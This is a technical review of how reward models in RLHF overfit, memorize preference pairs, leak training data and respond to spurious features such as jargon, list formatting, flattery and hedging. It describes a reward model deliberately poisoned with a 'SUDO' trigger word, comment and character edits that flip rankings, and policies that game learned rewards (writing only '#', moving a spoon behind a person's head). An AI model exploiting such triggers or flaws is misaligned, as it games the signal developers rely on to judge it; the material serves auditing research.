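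If every margin grows by the same factor, the developer can restore the old policy by raising β or rescaling the scores, because multiplying all scores by 3.5 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 3.5. Best-of-n sampling would not change, since it uses only the order of the scores. Uneven growth is harder to correct, because a memorized label may raise the scores of a few responses and similar ones, and no single adjustment to β removes that error while leaving the correct scores as they were.

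One part of RewardBench 2 is relevant to uneven growth in rewards. It uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The benchmark score depends partly on whether every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant affects neither, so a change in the benchmark score reflects a change in the relative rewards. For the Tulu model and data, going from one epoch to three lowered the benchmark score from 40.3 to 31.1 at the highest learning rate but raised it from 51.7 to 58.2 at the middle one.

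The difference between loss and accuracy explains only part of the conflict. When Ouyang and colleagues kept the pairs from each ranking together instead of scattering them, accuracy improved along with loss, so the earlier overfitting had damaged the order of the scores too. Overfitting also damaged the order in Malik and colleagues' three-epoch model at the highest learning rate. Best-of-16 sampling got worse with that model, and stretching the scores without reordering them could not have caused that.

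### Other possible explanations

**Learning rate** has the clearest support within a single set of experiments. A crude measure of the total amount of training is the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs. The nine runs with the Tulu model and Tulu pairs line up well on this measure:

| Epochs × learning rate (in millionths) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 60.1 |
| 3 (one epoch at 3, or three at 1) | 60.0 in both runs |
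| 6 | 63.5 |
| 9 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 55.6 |
| 40 | 52.9 |
| 60 | 49.8 |

Scores rise to a peak and then fall with more training, and it seems to matter little whether that training comes from larger updates or more passes. At the highest learning rate, the model was already past the peak after one epoch, before it had seen any pair twice. If so, a second epoch helps when the first has trained the model too little. However, these are single runs, and the measure ignores how the learning rate changes during training.

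The same explanation does not fit the InstructGPT results. If only the total size of the updates mattered, a 50% higher learning rate should have done about half the damage of a second epoch. Ouyang and colleagues instead saw similar performance at the higher rate and obvious overfitting with more epochs, which suggests that repeating the data was itself harmful.

Label noise could account for that harm. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed, so a second pass gave the network another chance to memorize unpredictable choices. Labels from GPT-4o are more consistent, and learning them more thoroughly may do less damage. Noise in the test data also affects whether growing confidence looks like overfitting or progress. In the worked example, widening the margins from 0.85 to 3 raised the loss from 0.61 to 0.95. If the model is instead right on 95 of 100 held-out pairs, as it could be with clean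 labels, the same change lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.20.

To test this explanation, a developer would need to vary the noise and the number of epochs together. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on deliberately reversed preferences, which performed badly. But the ones they list in their PPO experiments were all trained for a single epoch, so the results don't show whether noise makes additional epochs more harmful.

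There is only weak evidence that dataset size determines how extra epochs affect a reward model. At the middle learning rate, a second epoch added 3.5 points with 270,000 Tulu pairs and only 1.1 points with 80,000 Skywork pairs. This is consistent with a size effect, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and labels. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT training set had only about 18,000 pairs, and five epochs did not significantly lower accuracy there. InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, so it is one of the larger datasets by pair count. The number of separate prompts probably better indicates how much independent information a dataset contains.

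**The starting model** affects how much a second epoch helps. With the same pairs and learning rate, the Tulu model gained 3.5 points and the Qwen model 0.3. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with several starting points for their reward model, but all were versions of GPT-3, so that comparison is weak evidence about newer models with much more pretraining.

The validation set also differs between the experiments. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on new comparisons of the same kind as the training data, as the definition of overfitting requires. RewardBench 2 has new prompts, responses from 20 models or from human writers, and labels that its developers checked in various ways. It measures whether a reward model can recognise problems such as factual errors and failures to follow instructions. A second epoch could make a model worse at predicting its own labellers' choices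 but better at recognising these problems, and its RewardBench 2 score would reflect only the improvement.

These results make one epoch a sensible starting point for noisy human comparisons, especially when many pairs share a response, but they don't support it as a general limit. A developer with cleaner labels and a low learning rate has good reason to try two epochs. Each of held-out loss, accuracy and the spread of the margins is worth checking, since any one can get worse without the others.

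### Decline within one epoch in direct preference optimization

In DPO the policy is also an implicit reward model, so any overfitting changes the policy immediately. Some developers have repeated the data anyway. For example, the developers of Zephyr, an open chat model from 2023, ran DPO for several epochs.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the output can get worse well before the first epoch ends. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants that replace the logistic loss with other functions of the margin. For each they tried seven values of β and saved checkpoints during the epoch. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With a small β, which lets the policy move far from its starting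 point, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept growing.

Repeated passes over the data cannot explain a peak that early. Responses that recur in several pairs could still have caused some hidden repetition, as they did for InstructGPT, but the link with KL divergence suggests overoptimization. IPO, a variant that penalizes margins above a fixed target, declined less than DPO. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant.

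Rafailov and colleagues reproduced part of the mechanism in a toy problem with a single preference pair. They first trained a small network to imitate the chosen sequence, then trained it on the pair with each of the three methods. The probability of the sequences in the pair fell during training, and a substantial share of it moved to sequences that were not in the data. This can happen because the losses constrain only the difference between the two responses in a pair.

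Standard validation measures were poor guides to summary quality in the summarization runs. For DPO, the implicit reward model's accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate, and the training loss was no more useful. To find the best checkpoint, a developer would have to sample summaries at several points during the epoch and have someone judge them.

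## Measuring what reward models memorize

Held-out loss and accuracy can show that a reward model has overfitted, but not which pairs it memorized or what those pairs have in common. To find this out, Verhoeven and colleagues (July 2026) trained the same reward model many times on different parts of a dataset and estimated each pair's counterfactual memorization. They knew of no earlier study of memorization in reward models.

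### Counterfactual memorization

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) defined this measure for classifiers. In a formula, the version that Verhoeven and colleagues use for preference pairs is

CM = E[p | trained on the pair] − E[p | not trained on the pair].

Here p = σ(r_c − r_r) is the probability the reward model gives to the person's actual choice, and E is an average over training runs. Below, we call the two terms the seen and the unseen probability.

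Suppose a user preferred a curt refusal to a long, helpful answer. Twenty models that trained on this pair give the user's choice an average probability of 0.92. Five models that did not train on it give 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60, which averages 0.40. The pair's memorization is the difference, 0.52. Most of the models that did not train on the pair rate the other response higher.

The difference between the seen and unseen probabilities does not by itself show how well the models predict a pair. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 has a memorization of 0.05, and so does a pair with 0.35 and 0.30, although the models have learned to predict the first and failed on the second. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore plot every pair on a memorization map, with the seen probability on the horizontal axis and the unseen probability on the vertical. Pairs on the diagonal have no memorization,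 and the most memorized pairs lie in the bottom right corner.

The average of Feldman's memorization measure over a dataset equals the expected gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones, but a wide gap does not necessarily mean overfitting.

Researchers had already applied the measure to ordinary language models. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a project that trained 400 such models and found that the most memorized texts were unconventional ones, such as tables, multilingual passages and text in capitals.

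### Twenty-five reward models per dataset

In PRISM, people from 38 countries rated responses to their own prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. They saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models in the first turn of each conversation, and two responses from the model that had won in each later turn. In Community, all four responses in a turn came from Llama 3.3 70B, and users only picked the best, so each turn gives three pairs of the winner and one other response.

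Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset, starting from the small open model Llama-3.2-1B. Each pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out from the other five. They included or held out all of a user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn the user's taste from some pairs and then be tested on the rest. Holding out one user removes about 40 pairs in PRISM and 180 in Community, so a high memorization value for a pair could mean that the models learned from the user's other pairs. This is a less likely explanation for most of the results, because memorization varied much more within users than between them.

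The reward models trained for three epochs, although validation accuracy was best after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. The extra epochs were partly meant to make memorization easier to study. The findings therefore describe mildly overfitted models, and training for one epoch would probably produce less memorization.

Five runs per pair also give a noisy estimate of the unseen probability. In the refusal example, the 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.07. This noise matters little for averages over thousands of pairs, but it makes the value for any single pair unreliable.

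To save compute, Verhoeven and colleagues used LoRA, which trained 22.5 million added weights, or 2% of the total. Earlier work mostly found that such methods memorize less than full fine-tuning, so the measured amounts of memorization may be underestimates. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model, using eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair, found slightly more memorization, and its results correlated strongly with the original ones. The repeat doesn't show what happens in reward models many times larger.

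On both maps, most pairs are near the top right corner, where models predict the choice well whether or not they were trained on the pair, and few pairs are highly memorized.

### Linking memorization to features

To find out what memorized pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues used automatic tools and language models to annotate each response with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, compliance with the request and sycophancy. They added the datasets' information about users and response models. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's seen probability, unseen probability and memorization from the differences between the two responses. On pairs the network had not been trained on, it explained 39% of the variance in memorization for PRISM and 33% for Community.

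They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for each prediction among the features. If the network predicts 0.35 for a pair and its average prediction is 0.20, the features' Shapley values for that pair add up to 0.15. The table gives the average size of the combined value for selected groups of features, and only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| Feature group | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | PRISM: memorization | Community: seen | Community: unseen | Community: memorization |
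|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, disclaimers and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| User characteristics | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

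In a separate analysis, Verhoeven and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, so they did not need to choose a list of features in advance. They trained it to reconstruct the difference between the base model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair, and to predict which of four regions of the memorization map the pair belonged to. About four of 32 features were active for each pair. GPT-5 then wrote a description of each feature from examples, and a smaller model checked the descriptions.

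Both methods find associations, but they can't prove that a feature caused a reward model to memorize a pair. Verhoeven and colleagues say that proving this would require intervening on the model's internal representations.

### Strong preferences

The user margin was the best predictor of memorization in Community and the second best in PRISM. In PRISM, the seen probability rose steadily with the gap between a person's two ratings, while the unseen probability hardly changed except at the extremes. A reward model that had not trained on a pair did little better when the person greatly preferred one response than when the two ratings were close.

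Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. In their view, a reward model should learn general rules for obvious comparisons and save memorization for difficult ones, such as those between subtly different responses. They suspect the Bradley-Terry loss causes the problem, because training can lower it by pushing the scores in clear-cut pairs further apart.

Part of the PRISM result may instead come from the training recipe, which put the user margin into the loss. The recipe follows Meta's Llama 2, which used the loss −log σ(r_c − r_r − m), where m rises in steps from 0 to 1 as the preference gets stronger. A pair with m = 1 and a score margin of 3 then has the same loss as a pair with m = 0 and a score margin of 2, but their predicted probabilities are 0.95 and 0.88 respectively. Verhoeven and colleagues print a formula that adds m instead, which would have the opposite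 effect, so the direction of this contribution is uncertain.

Community has no ratings, and its loss had no such term. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the margin there from how often people chose each response, using prompts that several people had judged. This creates a different problem, because pairs that people disagree on would show little memorization under any loss function. A reward model gives the same two responses a single probability, so if people split evenly, fitting half of their choices better means fitting the other half worse.

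### Which model wrote the response, and who judged it

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which models had written the two responses. The reward models never received the models' names, but they could pick up each model's style. Their average scores ranked the 21 models much as users did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 to 0.85. The reward models had learned to favour certain models and memorized the pairs in which a favoured model's response lost. On such pairs, they did moderately worse than usual if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they had not.

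Verhoeven and colleagues class this as a dataset artifact. That is only partly fair, because some of the models probably did write better answers, which made their style a useful clue to quality. But the clue works only while good style and good content come from the same models, and a policy could copy the style without improving the content.

In Community, user characteristics came second to the user margin, mainly because of people with at most a secondary education. The reward models predicted these people's choices less well than others' even after training on them, and did worse without that training. No model received anyone's education level, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics between this group and other users. Almost everyone in the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to bring in less educated people, and the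 researchers conclude that the models memorized a trace of that wave. However, the second wave contained hardly anyone else, so the effects of recruitment and education cannot be separated in this data. These users may instead have had different preferences.

### Length and compliance

Length and complexity predicted the unseen probability better than the seen one. In PRISM, reward models tended to do well on unseen pairs when the chosen response was longer or more complex. When it was shorter, they did worse unless they had trained on the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models over-apply a simple rule to new pairs and memorize the exceptions. The autoencoder analysis found a similar pattern. Pairs with a high seen but low unseen probability tended to have brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word, whereas pairs where both probabilities were high had long, neutral chosen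 responses that did what the user asked.

The results on Community support this much less clearly. The correlation between the difference in token count and its contribution to memorization was −0.78 in PRISM but only −0.23 in Community, and the autoencoder separated the regions poorly. Verhoeven and colleagues think the reason is that responses from a single model differ too subtly.

The models also easily predicted a person's choice when the chosen response complied with the request. Their predictions depended more on having trained on the pair when the chosen response had disclaimers or commented on itself. There is little evidence on outright refusals, because under 2% of PRISM pairs and almost no Community pairs had one response that refused and one that didn't.

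These reward models' predictions on unseen pairs got worse when only the chosen response adopted the user's framing without question. Contrary to the usual worry about sycophancy, the models seem, if anything, to have scored such responses lower. To confirm any of these rules, researchers have to change one feature of a response while keeping the rest fixed, and see whether the score changes.

### When memorization helps

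Feldman argues that some tasks cannot be learned well without memorization. Many datasets have a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. If a kind appears only once, the rest of the data may give no hint of its label, in which case a model can get it right only by memorizing that example. Some of these single examples are oddities that will hardly ever recur, while others represent kinds that make up around 1/n of future data, where n is the size of the dataset. Nobody can tell the two apart from one example, so the best strategy is to memorize both.

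Under the theorem, a model's expected error rises by at least τ for each example that is the only one of its kind and that the model fails to fit. Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates τ for n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, guessing gets 90% of these wrong, so the error rises by 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. This is large compared with the best achievable error of about 15%. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features.

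Label noise reduces the benefit of memorization. Memorizing a single example still helps if its label is more likely to be right than any other, but the gain is proportional to the label's lead over the next most likely one. If a two-way label is right with probability 0.73, the lead is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, so the gain is less than half of what it would be with perfect labels. When the dataset contains many similar examples, the model can learn the right label from them, and memorizing a wrong one can do harm. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also says that memorization may hurt when noise is high.

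Feldman's argument weakens the claim that reward models memorize the wrong pairs. People choose most reliably when they strongly prefer one response, so high-margin pairs are better candidates for memorization than close calls, whose labels are nearly random. The more troubling part of the PRISM result is that reward models could barely use the strength of a preference on pairs they had not trained on, which suggests that they had not learned what people cared about.

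The argument also depends on new examples coming from the same source as the training data. If they do, a wrong label on a rare kind of response does little harm, because such responses stay rare. But a policy trained on the reward model's scores can make them common, as in the bandit example.

### InstructGPT's test across labeller groups

Ouyang and colleagues ran an earlier test of whether reward models learn the habits of particular labellers, which required far fewer resources. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds. Accuracy dropped only slightly on the left-out group, from 72.4% to 69.6%, which suggests that most of what the models had learned was common to all the labellers.

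The test would miss many of the artifacts that Verhoeven and colleagues describe. Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers and gave them detailed instructions, so the groups were probably more alike than PRISM's users. The groups presumably also compared responses from the same set of models, so a reward model that favoured one model's style could do equally well on every group. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend test sets that hold out entire response models as well as groups of users.

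### Whether memorized preferences reach the policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives only prompts and scores, not the preference data, so it can reproduce a memorized response only if it first happens to write something similar. Pappu, Porter and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). They generated 6,554 short Python programs with a language model. In about 1,500 programs, they replaced a file path with one of 100 invented paths resembling personal information, and labelled these examples as good.

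The reward model clearly separated the good file-path examples from the bad. Pappu and colleagues then gave each policy the beginning of an example. They counted the example as memorized if the policy's continuation differed from the original by at most 10% in edit distance and a control model trained without this data did not reproduce it. The table shows how often the policy reproduced the invented paths.

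| How the examples were used | Ordinary examples | Invented file paths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, 2 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, 7 billion parameters | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Like DPO, IPO trains the policy directly on the preference data. Models trained with IPO reproduced ordinary examples about as often as fine-tuned models did, but the comparison is loose because the IPO runs started from different models. Pappu and colleagues found no invented paths after reinforcement learning, even when they weakened the KL penalty and trained the reward model only on file-path examples.

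The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain the zero. Suppose the starting model would write a path once in 10^15 attempts, and the path's high score multiplies its odds by e^20, or about 500 million. The best policy would still write it only about once in two million. In practice, training would almost certainly never sample the path, so the policy would never receive its score.

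A policy can also carry traces of its training data without reproducing any of it. Membership inference attacks use these traces to guess whether a given example was in the training set. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) compared how likely each response was under the trained policy and under a reference model, expressed as a ratio. They scored each preference pair by subtracting the rejected response's ratio from the chosen response's. They report the probability that a random training pair scores higher than a random unseen pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Mistral 7B trained on Stack Exchange answers, this was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. The PPO policy also received a higher average reward, so it had not simply learned less.

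On film reviews, where the task was to write something positive, the attack on the same model reached only 0.56 after DPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the easier task, since the model could tell chosen from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of an epoch. Their attack targets only the policy. The reward model trains directly on the preference pairs, so releasing it may expose data that the policy does not.

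Results from reinforcement learning without a learned reward model are mixed. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports that training on mathematics with verifiable rewards left a far weaker membership signal than supervised fine-tuning, because the reward checks only the final answer, not the reference solution. But *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained with PPO reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from 10^−11 to 10^−5 during training. The policy reads these questions as prompts, so the result doesn't show that preference pairs leak through a reward model.

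Barbero and colleagues also estimate from supervised training data that string matching misses at least 90% of memorized examples. For instance, it can miss a question that reappears with different answer options. The edit distances Pappu and colleagues used could have the same weakness. However, Barbero and colleagues had no control model, so some of their matches may be questions that a similar model would write without having trained on them.

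The policy did learn a much simpler pattern in the code experiments. With a weak KL penalty and a reward model trained on all the data, it ended up writing only "#", the character that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the ordinary examples, all of which had positive labels. Pappu and colleagues think the reward model learned to associate comments with a high score. A code model already writes comments often, unlike invented file paths, so reinforcement learning had many chances to reward comments.

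## Testing reward models for spurious features

In the code-completion experiment, the link between comments and high scores became apparent only after a policy had filled its output with "#". Auditors can look for such features in a finished reward model before any policy trains against it. They change one property of a response, keep its quality the same and record the score again. If the score changes, the reward model is responding to the property itself.

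### How an edit test works

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the health benefits of exercise. A plain answer explains that exercise helps people keep a healthy blood pressure and weight. An edited version makes much the same claim with terms like "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". If a reward model scores the plain answer at 1.0 and the edited one at 1.5, the extra 0.5 looks like a reward for jargon.

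When a language model edits an answer to add a property such as jargon, it may also change other things, such as the grammar or the rhythm. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each edited answer to remove the property, and they compared the two rewrites. Suppose the original answer scores 1.0 and the version with jargon scores 1.5. If the version with the jargon removed scores 1.3, then 0.3 of the apparent gain came from the rewriting and 0.2 from the jargon. This correction works only if both rewrites have the same side effects.

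Rewriting twice doesn't help when the edit itself changes the quality of the answer. In the paper's examples, the lengthened answer also recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day and mentions a stress hormone, so it may deserve a higher score. The answer edited to be vague no longer explains how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes, so it deserves a lower score. An auditor who assumed equal quality would overstate the bias toward length and understate the bias toward vagueness.

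Auditors can address this in several ways. They can ask people to judge the same pairs, which shows how much of the change in score reflects a real difference in quality. They can make the same edit to both the chosen and the rejected response and check whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order. They can also use questions with a known answer, so that they can change a response's wording without changing whether it is correct.

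### Formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery

The easiest check on formatting is to count marks. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting double asterisks, and also counts exclamation marks and paragraph breaks. But a response with more bold text may also be better organized, so a correlation between the count and the score does not prove that the marks raise the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used edited responses in their own audit, cite earlier research that found preferences for lists, emojis and similar markers to be widespread and easy to amplify in training.

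The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork pairs, with about 100 questions for each of five properties. For four of the properties, three paid annotators judged each pair and the majority decided. The researchers judged the pairs for the fifth property, vagueness, themselves because the questions were about natural language processing research.

| Property added | Reward models scored the edited answer higher | People preferred the edited answer |
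|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

How often reward models favour a property should be compared with how often people do, not with 50%. People favoured jargon in only a fifth of the pairs, so the reward models' rate of slightly under half suggests a bias towards it. With around 90 usable pairs per property, the human percentages could be off by about 10 points either way, but the gaps for length and jargon are too large to be sampling noise.

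Similar rates can also hide disagreement about individual answers. People and reward models chose the agreeable answer about equally often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with about 50% if both had chosen at random. For list structure, they disagreed on only 12.6%.

The reward models' apparent preference for vague answers may come partly from formatting, since the same models strongly favoured structured answers. In the one full example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is organised under labelled headings, while the specific one is ordinary prose.

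Language models used as judges had a much stronger bias toward agreement. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Switching from a scalar reward model to a judge can therefore replace one bias with another.

### Agreement and hedging when the answer is known

Unlike a warm tone, which is partly a matter of taste, agreeing with a false statement is an error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for this error with questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the correct option its highest score. Then they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt and scored the options again.

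When the user suggested a wrong answer, all five reward models often scored it highest. The rate ranged from 24% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model to 63% for an older model based on DeBERTa, and one of the newer models reached 58%. Each model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, so an inability to identify that answer can't explain the change. This is compatible with the milder result of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who measured agreeable wording rather than acceptance of a false answer.

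Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score doubt by putting a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer lowest. Every model tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

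### Paraphrases and other small changes

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models still rank responses in the same order when the wording changes. They applied 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, and used the edited pairs to test ten leading models from late 2024. Since an edit can make a response slightly worse, they usually applied the same edit to both responses and measured how often the better one still scored higher. The table gives results for one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

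| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91% | 92% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 70B | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% | 22% |

The comments in the last two rows do not affect what the programs do. When both programs had the same comment, the model's ranking of them did not change. When the comments differed, the ranking depended mostly on the comments rather than the code. Other models failed the same test, including the two with 70 billion parameters.

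The paraphrase result is more worrying for ordinary use, because nobody designed those edits to mislead. It is also harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand, and some of the 16-point drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

A test that makes the same edit to both responses in a pair can miss a spurious feature. If quotation marks added 2 points to every score, the ranking within each pair would stay the same and the test would detect nothing. A policy could still gain those 2 points by adding quotation marks to its answers. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically while leaving accuracy almost intact. An audit therefore needs to check the scores of individual responses as well as their ranking within pairs.

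*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for edits that reverse a reward model's choice. For each pair of responses that a model ordered correctly, the method finds the words or word pieces that most influence the difference in scores. GPT-4o rewrites the top five in each response without changing the meaning, and the process repeats up to 15 times until the order flips. On human comparisons about harmlessness, this reversed the order of 41% of pairs with a newer Skywork model and 53% with Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety.

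For many pairs, some paraphrase reverses the ranking, but these rates don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would. A second kind of edit added a warning to the better response, for example that it "may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. This reversed the Skywork model's ranking for 36% of pairs. Part of this effect may not be an error, since a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with such a warning.

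The study then used sparse autoencoders to look for traces of the successful edits inside the reward models. For the Skywork model, a classifier using the autoencoder's features distinguished edited pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one using the model's raw internal state. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%, probably because it had learned some of GPT-4o's style along with the signs of instability.

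One of the reward models in the same study serves as a positive control. The word "SUDO" in the prompt is a known spurious feature for this model because its developers poisoned 10% of the training examples with it. Adding the word reversed the model's ranking of 92.5% of the harmlessness pairs it had ordered correctly. An edit test can thus easily find a planted feature if the auditor knows which word to try, but the test doesn't help identify that word.

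### Favouring particular response models

Reward models can learn to recognize the style of particular language models, as the memorization results on PRISM suggested. Fein and colleagues tested for this with 4,800 responses from 24 language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability the model assigned to a response, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the response reads more like that model's writing than like the others'. They correlated this value with the reward.

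The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute value for each of the five reward models. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variance in reward rankings.

Unlike an edit test, this comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. If one language model writes better answers than the rest, even a perfectly fair reward model's scores would correlate positively with that language model's style. To separate style from quality, an auditor could have several language models rewrite the same answer and ask people whether the versions differ in quality. Until someone does that, the correlations are only a reason for suspicion. Fein and colleagues suggest that a familiar style might partly explain why reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and the policy share a base model.

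### Causal confusion when the true reward is known

With human preferences, nobody knows the true reward, so it is hard to prove that a reward model has learned the wrong thing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using simulated robot tasks, each with a predefined true reward function. They used these functions to label pairs of robot movements, trained a reward model on 52,326 of the pairs, and then trained a policy against it. Causal confusion is a model's reliance on spurious features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it arises in reward learning.

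| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Accuracy on unseen pairs was close to accuracy on the training pairs, so the reward models had not overfitted. Reinforcement learning had not failed to optimize the learned reward either. In the reaching task, the bad policy averaged 45.0 under that reward and the good policy averaged 3.4.

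In the feeding robot example, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training movements, the spoon approached from the front, where this distance shrinks together with the signed difference in position (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it). The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

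In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant features by removing them from the reward model's inputs. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's action, but the reward model also received the joint angles and their speeds. With those inputs, the policy folded the robot's arm and spun it. Removing them made the policy perform far better, and performance fell almost linearly as the number of irrelevant inputs increased. Because only the inputs changed, this is direct evidence that the irrelevant features caused the poor performance.

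Removing the irrelevant inputs slightly improved held-out accuracy, so the data contained some evidence that they were irrelevant. Across all the experiments, however, accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language. The simulated labels came from a simple formula, and the reward models received a short list of numbers. A developer can delete a joint angle from such a list or strip bold marks from a text before scoring it, but has no similar way to remove vagueness or flattery from the input, because the reward model needs the text of the answer.

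### Where a bias comes from

A reward model may favour a property because people favour it, because the property goes with quality in one particular dataset, or because the pretrained base model already leaned that way. An edit test on the finished model gives the same result in all three cases. Each source calls for a different further test:

| Source of the bias | Test | Result that points to this source |
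|---|---|---|
| People favour the property | People judge the edited pairs | They choose the edited answer about as often as the reward model does |
| It goes with quality in the dataset | Train the same base model on data without the correlation | The bias shrinks |
| The base model already had it | Train different base models on the same data | The bias differs between them |

List structure seems to belong to the first row, since people chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did. A policy may still use lists where prose would serve better, and the developer then has to decide whether to follow people's preferences.

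The reward models' results on jargon look more like an effect of the dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found that when only one response contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On edited pairs, which isolate the jargon, reward models chose the response with jargon 47.5% of the time, which is closer to that figure than to people's 20.9%. This evidence is indirect, because different people judged different questions in the two cases. The dataset explains the results on vagueness less well, because vagueness had about the same relation to the training labels as to people's choices on the edited pairs. The data give no obvious reason for reward models to favour it.

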